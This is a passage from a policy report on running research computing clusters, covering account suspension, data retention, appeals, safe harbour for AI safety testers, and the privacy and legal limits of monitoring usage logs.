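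These corrections do not fully solve the problem, because someone can dispute the new figures too. A facility could decide in advance that nobody loses access without evidence about that particular account or project, however bad the imagined harm. The size of the harm would then affect how fast staff act and who decides. An alert about a dangerous biological model might go to a biosafety officer within the hour, with the job on hold until she reviews it, while an alert about an odd simulation might wait until Monday. The drawback is that the facility would have chosen not to restrict a job that looked entirely normal but began a real disaster.

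### What happens to the data

Policies differ on what happens to a researcher's files when she loses access. *Account Policies*, from NERSC, the US Department of Energy centre that runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, lets people whose projects have ended log in for 14 days without running jobs, then retrieve data for another 60 days. After a security violation, however, NERSC may deactivate the account immediately and delete the password and login token.

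Other facilities set their own periods. The table compares NERSC's rules with the University of Miami's *IDSC ACS Policies*, Chameleon's *Acceptable Use Policy* (for an American computing testbed), the Alliance Federation's *Terms of Service* for Canada's national service, and Google Cloud's commercial *Project suspension guidelines*.

| Facility | Situation | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
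| NERSC | Routine end of a user's projects | User has a 60-day period to retrieve it |
| University of Miami | Suspended account | Account disabled after 90 days; deletion 30 days later |
| Chameleon | Project ends or staff terminate it | Stays for 30 days; archived data for 18 months |
| Alliance Federation | Access revoked or expired | Kept for a year, except temporary data |
| Google Cloud | Suspended project | Marked for deletion after nine months |
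| Empire AI | Staff detect misuse | Staff may remove it at any time without notice |

NERSC's retrieval period would also be a good restriction in some cases of suspected misuse. If staff are worried about what a user might run, they can let her keep copying her results while they investigate. It would be the wrong choice for a stolen account or a harmful dataset, where the danger is that someone will copy the files.

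AI projects are particularly at risk of losing temporary data when their access is suspended. Researchers often keep saved copies of a half-trained model in scratch storage, the fast temporary space on a cluster. The Canadian service may delete scratch files at any time after it revokes access, and Empire AI makes no backups. Staff who suspend an account should therefore copy the latest saved model before it is automatically deleted, or switch off automatic deletion for that project.

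The files may also belong to other people. At Empire AI, the data belongs to the principal investigator and the project. Under NLR's *Appropriate Use Policy*, staff may transfer a former user's data to someone such as a principal investigator on the same project. If a facility suspends a student, it should make this kind of transfer early for data that isn't under suspicion, so that her colleagues can keep working.

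Slurm can send a running job a warning signal before ending it, which gives a well-written training script time to save its progress. Staff can hold queued jobs instead of deleting them. Both measures take little effort and make a mistaken suspension easier to reverse.

### Appeals and lost time

Many procedures for restoring access seem designed for people who did something wrong. At NLR, a user regains access after acknowledging the situation and agreeing on a remedy, but a researcher flagged by a false alert has nothing to remedy. When NERSC disables a user for sharing an account, the principal investigator or a project manager must explain why it happened and promise that it will not happen again. At Bristol, a supervisor, line manager or sponsor must request reinstatement. This is convenient for staff, who get a senior person's word, but it leaves a student stuck if her supervisor is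 away or is the person who reported her.

When Google Cloud suspends a project, it emails the project's owners and tells them how to appeal. It also advises having more than one owner, because suspending a project's only owner suspends the project too. A research team should likewise have a second person who can represent it.

A facility's suspension notice should give the reason, the jobs involved, the date the suspension ends, and the name of someone who took no part in the decision and can overturn it. Two working days is a reasonable deadline for answering an appeal, since the suspension lasts five. Staff may have to leave details that would help an intruder out of the notice, but they can show them to the person who hears the appeal. To contest a cap or lower priority, replying to the original email is probably enough.

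If the alert was wrong, the operator should return the lost computing time. Chameleon accepts refund requests for jobs that fail because of its hardware or system software, and could treat a mistaken restriction the same way. GÉANT's *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use*, a template for research infrastructures, allows an operator to suspend a user without notice or compensation, but an operator that adopts this clause can still choose to return the time.

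Refunds would use very little of a cluster's capacity. If staff stop a job on eight GPUs six hours after it last saved its progress, the researcher loses 48 GPU-hours. If this happened to all six people with false alerts in the earlier example, the month's refunds would total 288 GPU-hours, or 0.05% of the 576,000 GPU-hours that an 800-GPU cluster provides in a month.

Refunding compute hours may not be enough to make up for a mistaken suspension. A five-day suspension also leaves the researcher five fewer days to use the allocation, so the operator should extend it by at least five days and raise the project's priority for a while. The operator cannot undo a missed conference deadline. A letter confirming that the researcher did nothing wrong might help with a supervisor or funder who heard about the suspension.

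### Protecting good-faith safety research

Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour have more reason than most to worry about losing access, because their work can look like abuse. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already had such promises from companies and safeguards from the US Justice Department, while people who evaluate AI models had nothing comparable.

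The letter followed a study of AI companies' policies by Longpre and colleagues. According to Stanford HAI, they found that researchers had to either wait for access programmes that did not respond or risk breaking company rules and losing their accounts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts this way at many companies, and that some also fear that testing a company will hurt their chances of a job there.

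The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes commitments from both companies and researchers. Companies would voluntarily promise not to sue or penalise good-faith researchers, even if the findings exposed the companies to criticism. Researchers would protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the companies' business.

US law has changed only slightly since then. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office and the Justice Department acknowledged the gap, but the Copyright Office granted no exemption. Some testing could therefore still break the law against bypassing digital locks or the main US anti-hacking law.

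In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard set of authorisations and legal protections for good-faith AI testing, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026) reports that it extends a safe harbour for software testing that HackerOne introduced in 2022 and describes as widely adopted. Researchers get this protection only from organisations that adopt the standard, so its value depends on whether the developers of the most widely used models adopt it.

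A research facility can make a similar promise about its own machines. Several already permit suspicious-looking work if the user asks first. Bristol and Chameleon can approve blockchain projects, and the Canadian service allows scans for security weaknesses with prior written authorisation. If a safety project has declared its sensitive work, the operator could promise to ask the team before restricting that work, and never to refer a researcher for discipline over it. In return, the team would keep dangerous outputs contained, report changes of plan and stop a job when staff ask.

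The promise would give little protection to someone who used a declared project to attack outside computers, because the declaration would not cover those attacks. It also could not bind the police or the company that owns the model under test. But if a company complained about a team's work, the operator could keep the account open until it had compared the complaint with the declaration.

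## Protecting privacy while staying open and accountable

Even a researcher who never loses access leaves records of her activity on the machines, and people who read them may learn about her work before her colleagues do. The operator needs some of these records to check alerts, but it can decide which ones to keep, who may read them, and what to tell the people they describe.

### What usage records can expose

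Usage logs can easily reveal unpublished ideas. If a group that has always run simulations starts importing a deep-learning package, and its GPU-hours double in the month before a conference deadline, a rival who can read the logs may guess what the group's paper is about. Heim and colleagues, who want providers to use such records, concede in a footnote that collecting and analysing some metadata could expose details of a customer's data.

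Companies that use a facility have a similar worry about their products, because a competitor could estimate a model's size from its total training FLOP. Developers have often trained on around 20 tokens per parameter. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with N parameters then takes about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP. The 64-accelerator job in the earlier example used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which suggests a model with about 23 billion parameters. This estimate could be badly wrong, since a model with 7 billion parameters trained on far more data can need nearly the same total. The dates and the number of machines would still show when the company was training and roughly what it was spending.

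Usage logs don't normally contain patient data, but they do record the names users give their jobs and folders, and a job called "relapse_ward7_march" discloses something about a small group of patients. In politically sensitive fields, network records may be the bigger risk. A government that wants to know who is studying protests would be interested in records of regular downloads from an archive of protest videos.

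*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a design for running AI models across many machines, sets a useful standard for privacy claims. A claim has to specify what it protects, from which attacker, which components people must trust, and what an observer can see. The paper lists telemetry and usage receipts among the things to protect, and the host machine's administrator among the possible attackers. By that standard, "we encrypt the logs" is a weak promise, because encryption protects users from someone who steals the disk but not from the administrator whose job is to read the logs.

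### A constitutional case against intrusive checks

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) sets out a civil-liberties argument against laws that would make compute providers inspect their customers' work. The argument relies on the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government, and its First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech.

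Lu starts with the privacy protections that large cloud companies promise. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption and confidential computing, and their contracts limit when staff may look at customers' content. Customers who use these protections reasonably expect privacy. Users of a research cluster have much less reason to expect it, because administrators can usually open their files and many users have encrypted nothing.

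Because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, Lu also has to show that a company's search can count as the government's. Courts consider, among other things, whether the government compelled the search and whether the company meant mainly to help the government. The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. American companies must report such images when they find them but don't have to search for them, and several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are not government agents. Lu reaches the same conclusion about a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, because it would have required providers to report certain training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A law that required providers to search training data would be harder to defend.

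A public university is part of the state, so the Fourth Amendment may bind its staff directly, although courts give public employers some leeway to conduct work-related searches. A private university can enforce its own rules on its own machines, but it comes closer to being a government agent if it installs a scanner only because a law requires it to.

When a company has searched files for its own reasons, officials may look again without a warrant, but only at what the company saw. Courts disagree about whether an officer exceeds this limit by opening a file that software flagged but no employee opened. According to Lu, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that the officer does exceed it, while the Fifth and Sixth have held that the officer does not. A facility that refers a case to the police should therefore record exactly which files its staff looked at.

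Lu then argues that people who encrypt their data keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, just as if they had locked it in a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu draws on Kerr's critics, who reply that nobody can guess a good key the way anyone can learn a language. She adds that the Supreme Court has since treated digital records as more revealing than paper ones, for example when it required a warrant to search a phone.

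The third-party doctrine is a harder obstacle. Under it, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Lu accepts that the doctrine probably covers usage figures, such as how much computing a customer bought, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that callers have no such protection for the numbers they dial, but she thinks encrypted content keeps its protection.

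Accepting a provider's terms of service may count as agreeing to searches. One court found that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive had agreed in this way, but another held that an internet provider's right to look at emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. Lu thinks the large cloud companies' current terms may be too vague to count as consent.

The First Amendment part of the argument concerns the companies' own speech. The government may require a business to disclose plain, undisputed facts if this isn't too burdensome, and Lu expects the date and size of a training run to pass that test. Whether a model could help an attacker is a judgement, and a law that compelled providers to make it would face stricter review. Lu also argues that forcing a company to write software that breaks its own encryption would make it express a view on privacy that it rejects. Some commentators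 reply that purely functional code is not protected speech. Courts came close to deciding the question in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it get into a shooter's iPhone, but investigators found another way in. Lu's claim about encryption seems the weakest step in the argument, because a judge would have to treat an order to write software as an order to express a view.

Lu concludes that governments should limit themselves to objective usage figures where they can. She acknowledges that this gives regulators less information and makes compute monitoring less useful to them.

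The third-party doctrine has since weakened. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union. The U.S. Supreme Court held in June, by six to three, that obtaining such data is a search even though a third party holds it (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, draw two questions from the decision: how sensitive the data are, and whether the user shared them because she wanted the company to see or use them.

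These questions support Lu's case for encrypted research data, but they also cast doubt on what she conceded about usage figures. Researchers submit proposals for the operator to read, whereas the operator receives GPU counters only because the machine produces them. Hours of GPU time are not very sensitive, but a list of everyone who ran protein-design software in a particular week might be. Police could ask for that list much as they asked for a list of phones near the credit union. *Chatrie* was about location data, so nobody can be sure how a court would treat a list of software users. An operator that receives such a request should send it to the institution's lawyers before handing anything over.

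### Where Lu and Heim and colleagues disagree

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can determine a job's type and how much computing it has used from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. Ansari, reviewing hardware-level methods in April 2026, accepts that existing records cover the core indicators. If that is right, nobody needs a back door into customers' data, and much of Lu's argument would seem not to apply.

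The two sides agree on a good deal. Heim and colleagues call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and Lu would let governments collect plain usage figures. Both hope hardware will eventually let customers prove they have followed a rule without revealing anything else.

Lu's position differs from that of Heim and colleagues once somebody has to interpret the figures. A billing record can show that a job used 64 accelerators for 30 days, but someone has to infer from it that the job trained a model. Heim and colleagues warn that an error rate of 5% may be too high if false positives go to a regulator. Lu's safe category is limited to undisputed facts, and she lists scrutiny of customers' training activity among the duties that a court might find too burdensome. A law that required providers to run a classifier on readings they already hold would fall between the two positions,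 because it would require new analysis but no new data.

They also differ over how selective a report should be. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could protect privacy by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Most customers would then never appear in a government file. But the provider would have to decide whom to suspect, and Lu thinks a law may not be able to compel that kind of judgement. Reporting every large job would avoid the judgement but put many more people in the file.

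A facility that monitors under its own rules can take the selective approach fairly easily, since no law compels its judgements. But neither side helps it when a job's purpose matters. The two protein jobs described earlier were of the same type and size, so only their data could distinguish them, and Lu's objections apply most strongly to data.

### Recording queries and recording training runs

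According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), privacy is harder to protect when governments monitor how people use finished models than when they monitor training. Monitoring training means observing one developer's long computation, but monitoring use can mean recording each question a person asks a model. Ansari considers this closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. He also notes that a single query can involve a user, a provider's headquarters, a data centre and a chip maker in four different countries.

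How much private information a research facility collects depends largely on how people run the model. When a historian submits a job that uses an already trained model to sort letters, the scheduler records one entry. If 2,000 people each ask a campus chatbot ten questions a day, it handles 7.3 million questions a year, and some will be about the person's health, visa or supervisor. The operator needs only the number of tokens per department to plan capacity. If it also stores the text under people's names, its records will be nearly as private as personal letters.

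But Ansari's comparison doesn't hold for every job. A training set may contain the records of 50,000 patients, while the queries to a protein model may contain only sequences. An operator should therefore consider whose words or records would end up in the log, as well as whether the job is training or inference.

### What a European facility owes its users

At a facility in the European Union, a job log that can be traced to a person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The facility needs a legal basis for keeping it, which for a public university will usually be its public task. Consent is a poor basis, because a doctoral student can't freely refuse if refusing means losing access to the machine she needs. The facility must tell users what it collects and why, keep no more than it needs, and delete the data on time. It must also generally give people a copy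 of their own data if they ask.

Many operators will find the limit on reusing personal data for new purposes the most awkward rule. A facility that has collected power readings for years to plan repairs cannot simply start using them to judge its users' conduct. Heim and colleagues warn providers against processing personal data for purposes that lack a solid legal basis. The operator should write down the new purpose, check that the law allows it, and tell users before the monitoring starts.

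Systematic monitoring may also require a formal assessment of the risks to the people concerned. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, so a person should review any suspension that a classifier proposes. National law can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, staff councils generally have a say in technical systems that can monitor employees.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, for the objection that know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks by cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules. The objection seems too strong for a university that only confirms an applicant's enrolment, though it has more force if the university keeps a copy of every user's passport. Ansari regards it as unresolved whether the GDPR permits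 his per-query monitoring in the detail that enforcement would need.

Records that leave Europe need extra care. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and privacy groups were planning to challenge the replacement when Heim and colleagues wrote. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after it had trouble obtaining data that American companies stored abroad. A European facility that keeps its logs with an American cloud company should encrypt them first and hold the key itself.

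### Keeping less and hiding names

Collecting less data protects users from anyone who might read it, including the facility's own staff. The operator can often run a check on the spot and discard the raw data. It can look for cryptocurrency mining by comparing outgoing connections with a list of known mining servers and storing only the matches, which avoids building a history of the sites each researcher visits. It can also classify a job on the machine where it runs and keep only the label and a short summary. For a six-day job on eight GPUs, reading nine counters on each GPU once a second produces about 37 million readings. Keeping twenty summary figures a day for the job would reduce that to 120.

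However, a researcher whom the classifier has wrongly flagged may want the discarded readings as evidence of the mistake. The operator can keep raw readings for a few weeks, and longer only if they belong to an open case.

How long to keep the rest is a matter of judgement. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days as standard and 60 days for certain advanced models. Those logs are more sensitive than GPU readings because they can contain customers' text. A research facility might delete raw telemetry after 30 days and job summaries after a year, which would cover a typical allocation. Short retention periods can erase evidence before staff notice misuse. If an intruder arrives on 1 March and staff find out on 30 May, a 30-day limit will have erased the first two months, including the login that would show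 how the intruder got in. A facility should therefore keep login history longer than power readings, even though both are personal data.

Pseudonyms let staff work on alerts without knowing whose jobs they are looking at. The facility gives each user a random code and encrypts the table that matches codes with names. If the codes were computed from usernames alone, anyone with the staff directory could compute the code for every name and find the match. The facility also splits the key to the table so that no single person can identify a user. One official holds a random string of bits, and another holds a second string that looks random by itself but yields the key when combined with the first.

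If two officials each spend five minutes unsealing a name, the 610 alerts a month in the earlier example would take about 100 hours in total, and the officials would soon approve requests without reading them. Unsealing names only for the 15 alerts that remain after a second check would take two and a half hours. At least one of the two officials should work outside the operations team, for instance as the university's data protection officer, and both need deputies for emergencies.

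People can also be identified despite a pseudonym. Suppose a facility has 900 projects, and a curious administrator knows a colleague's field, starting month and usual job size, which are shared by a tenth, a twelfth and an eighth of the projects respectively. If these traits are unrelated, about 900 ÷ (10 × 12 × 8), or 0.9, other projects will match all three, so the administrator can probably pick out the colleague or narrow the choice to two. Pseudonyms protect the copy of the records that the monitoring staff use, but the scheduler must record who owns each job, so the few people who run it can still see the names. Under the GDPR, pseudonymized records remain personal data for a facility that holds the key linking pseudonyms to names.

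Confidential computing hides the job's content instead of the user's name. Recent processors from AMD and Intel, and Nvidia GPUs from the H100 on, can run a program in a sealed environment and produce a signed statement identifying the program. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will use such statements to prove, for example, that they did or did not train on a particular dataset, but say that nobody has yet fully validated these techniques in production. More than two years later, Ansari rates verified inference in sealed environments as near-term rather than ready, because the main providers have not built it into their AI services.

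Even a perfect version would not solve all of the operator's current problems. A signed statement could show that a known program trained on a file with a certain fingerprint, but someone would still have to know whether that file was harmless. Sealing a job does not necessarily hide its length, power draw or network traffic. Because staff cannot inspect sealed jobs, a facility that allows them has to rely more on vetting, size limits and closed network connections.

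### Publishing counts with random noise

A facility may want to publish how many projects it restricted last year without letting readers work out which ones. In a small department, reporting that one project lost access could be enough to identify a colleague. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that any one project has only a limited effect on them. A number called the privacy parameter sets the limit, and smaller values give more protection.

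With a privacy parameter of 0.5, any published figure is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely with a given project in the count as without it, so a reader learns little about that project from the figure. For a count, the noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is the largest change that one project can cause, divided by the privacy parameter. If a project can change the count by 1, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8, and the noise lies within 6 of zero 95% of the time.

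The noise is the same whatever the size of the count, so it matters much less for a large one:

| True number of restricted projects | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 300, across a country | 1% | 294 to 306 |
| 30, across a large programme | 9% | 24 to 36 |
| 3, on a small cluster | 94% | −3 to 9 |

A national total is still useful for nearly any purpose, but the public can learn almost nothing from the small cluster's figure. With three restricted projects, the cluster has about an 11% chance of publishing zero or less, and a cluster that restricted none has the same chance of publishing three or more. If the true number doubled to six the following year, the noise in the two figures would probably hide the change.

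The national body should add up the true counts and apply the noise once. If 50 clusters each added their own noise, the standard deviation of the total would be 2.8 × √50, or about 20. Applying it once requires all 50 clusters to trust the national body with their true counts. The national body should also publish only once a year. Twelve monthly figures with a parameter of 0.5 each could add up to a parameter of 6 for a project that appears in all of them, and e^6 is about 400. Keeping the total parameter for the year at 0.5 would require monthly noise with a standard deviation of about 34, which is more than the 25 restricted projects in an average month.

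The amount of noise needed also depends on what the facility counts. One project can set off hundreds of alerts, so a count of alerts would need hundreds of times as much noise as a count of projects. A small cluster could combine its figures with those of similar clusters. It could also show the exact numbers to a few outside reviewers who agree to keep them private, and this review is probably the better check on how staff behave.

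### What to tell users and the public

Users should know which signals the facility records, who reads them, how long it keeps them, when staff may open files, and when it passes information to the police or another institution. European facilities already have to provide most of this. Heim and colleagues also propose that commercial providers state in their terms of service how they collect, store and use measurements. A clear notice lets researchers take sensitive projects elsewhere before they upload anything, and it may deter some students from mining cryptocurrency.

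Few people read a detailed notice, and a determined user can learn from it what to avoid. The first problem is easy to fix by putting half a page on the allocation form and linking to the rest. The second is small, because most people already assume that a cluster logs jobs and connections.

American facilities have another reason to word their policies carefully. Lu describes a court that distinguished between a policy that mentioned law enforcement in passing and one that made clear the company would actively assist it. The court found that users of the second service had consented to a search. A sweeping sentence such as "users have no expectation of privacy" might therefore weaken a researcher's legal protection against police searches, even if the operator only wanted permission to look for mining programs. A narrow description of what staff do is more honest and gives up less of that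 protection.

Publishing figures on alerts and sanctions lets people outside the facility judge whether the monitoring is worthwhile. If a facility reported that it had opened researchers' files 40 times in a year and confirmed misuse once, its users and funders could reasonably ask why. The figures should include false alerts, contacts with researchers, file inspections, restrictions and successful appeals, because a count of confirmed cases alone would make any system look accurate.

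Operators have some good reasons to hesitate before publishing figures. A newspaper could report 600 false alerts as 600 suspects. Staff who expect criticism for high numbers may stop recording minor cases, and a count of zero may lead would-be intruders to think nobody is monitoring the system. These are mostly reasons to publish an explanation with each figure. The risk of identifying someone is more serious, and it justifies withholding details at a small facility that a national programme can publish.

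Whether to publish detection rules depends largely on how easily someone who knows them could get around them. Wistar and the University of Virginia publicly describe how they deal with overloaded login nodes and idle GPUs, which makes sense because they want users to change their behaviour. A limit on total computing also loses little effectiveness when published, because a large training run is hard to hide. But if a list of suspicious mining servers were published, miners could read it and move to a different server the same day.

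Keeping detection rules secret can create problems that operators may not notice. A researcher who does not know the rule cannot explain why it wrongly flags her simulations, and outside experts cannot test whether it flags one field more than others. The operator can publish the kinds of signal it uses, its measured error rates and the steps that follow an alert, while keeping exact thresholds and server lists private. An independent reviewer with authority to run test jobs should examine the private part every year, because a secret rule can stay wrong for a long time if nobody outside the team checks it.

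### A foreign partner and a hospital

Suppose a Dutch and a Chinese university are building an air pollution model together, and a funder then closes the Dutch cluster to Chinese citizens. A doctoral student in Beijing loses her account halfway through the project, although nobody suspects her of anything.

Nationality is very weak evidence of whether a person will misuse the cluster. Supporters of such a rule can point out that nationality is quick to check, and that an operator cannot control what happens to a model once someone has downloaded it. But if 200 users hold the barred nationality and one of them would have misused the cluster, the rule turns away 199 honest researchers and may not stop the other user, who could ask a colleague to submit the job. The student in Beijing may do the same for innocent reasons. The scheduler would then record her Dutch colleague's name, and staff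 would know less about who designed the work than before the rule.

The operator should first find out whom the rule covers. The American rule of November 2026, for example, depends on where a company or its parent is based, so an operator that checked passports would exclude people the rule does not cover. If the student does have to leave, the notice should state that she did nothing wrong, so that other facilities do not mistake it for a sanction. The operator can ask whether she may still retrieve her own results, and whether the team may move work on public data to another machine. Her colleagues should not run her jobs until a lawyer confirms that this is allowed, since some rules cover access through an intermediary.

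A company that sells chips to the Dutch university may need to know who uses them, but the university has a duty under privacy rules not to share its users' details without good reason. The university can usually start by telling the supplier how it checks users and how many have links to covered companies. It should share names and dates of birth only after the supplier has explained why the number isn't enough.

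In the second case, a hospital wants to train a model on patients' scans but doesn't have enough GPUs. The university's cluster has enough, but its administrators are not allowed to look at the scans. Under the GDPR, the hospital would normally be responsible for the patient data, and the computing facility would process them only on the hospital's instructions. Facility staff therefore cannot decide on their own to open the hospital's files when an alert looks odd. The facility remains responsible for its own usage logs.

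Removing names from the scans helps, but a rare condition and a date can still identify a person. Where the hardware supports it, the hospital can encrypt the files, keep the key, and release it only to a sealed environment that runs an agreed program. Otherwise, the facility can give the project its own machines and restrict which administrators can reach them, though the hospital then has to trust those administrators. The trained model also needs protection, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

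Before the first job runs, the two institutions have to agree on how to handle alerts. The hospital can name a person who is allowed to see the data and will answer questions within a working day. The facility can fix the number of GPUs, block outside connections and allow only the agreed program. If an alert remains unexplained, staff can stop the job, but they cannot read the files to check whether stopping it was right. A dishonest person at the hospital could exploit this, but the facility would still know which program ran, for how long and on how many GPUs, and nothing could leave through the network without a second person's approval. This is probably enough for a project with a known purpose that is backed by a hospital, but it would be a poor arrangement for an applicant nobody could vouch for.

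### Whether monitoring keeps researchers away

Privacy arguments often rest on the assumption that people who feel watched will drop risky topics or work elsewhere. Lu, Heim and colleagues, and Ansari discuss the legal and privacy costs of monitoring, but none of them measures whether it deters researchers. The law firms' accounts of the November 2026 rule don't include the number of collaborations it has ended, but they were written within days of its publication, probably too early to know. The nearest evidence is Longpre's report of safety researchers who lost their accounts after testing companies' models. It concerns company rules rather than monitoring on research clusters, and it does not show how common the problem is. The deterrent effect could still be large, even though these sources do not measure it.

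An operator's count of unfinished applications may show whether a new check puts applicants off, but small facilities will struggle to detect an effect. If the share who finish falls from 80% to 70%, with 100 applicants in each period, the standard error of the difference is about six percentage points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 400 applicants in each period, the standard error would be about three points, and the same fall would be hard to attribute to chance. Other things may change at the same time, such as the length of the form or the price of cloud credits, so the operator should also ask some of the people who gave up why they did.
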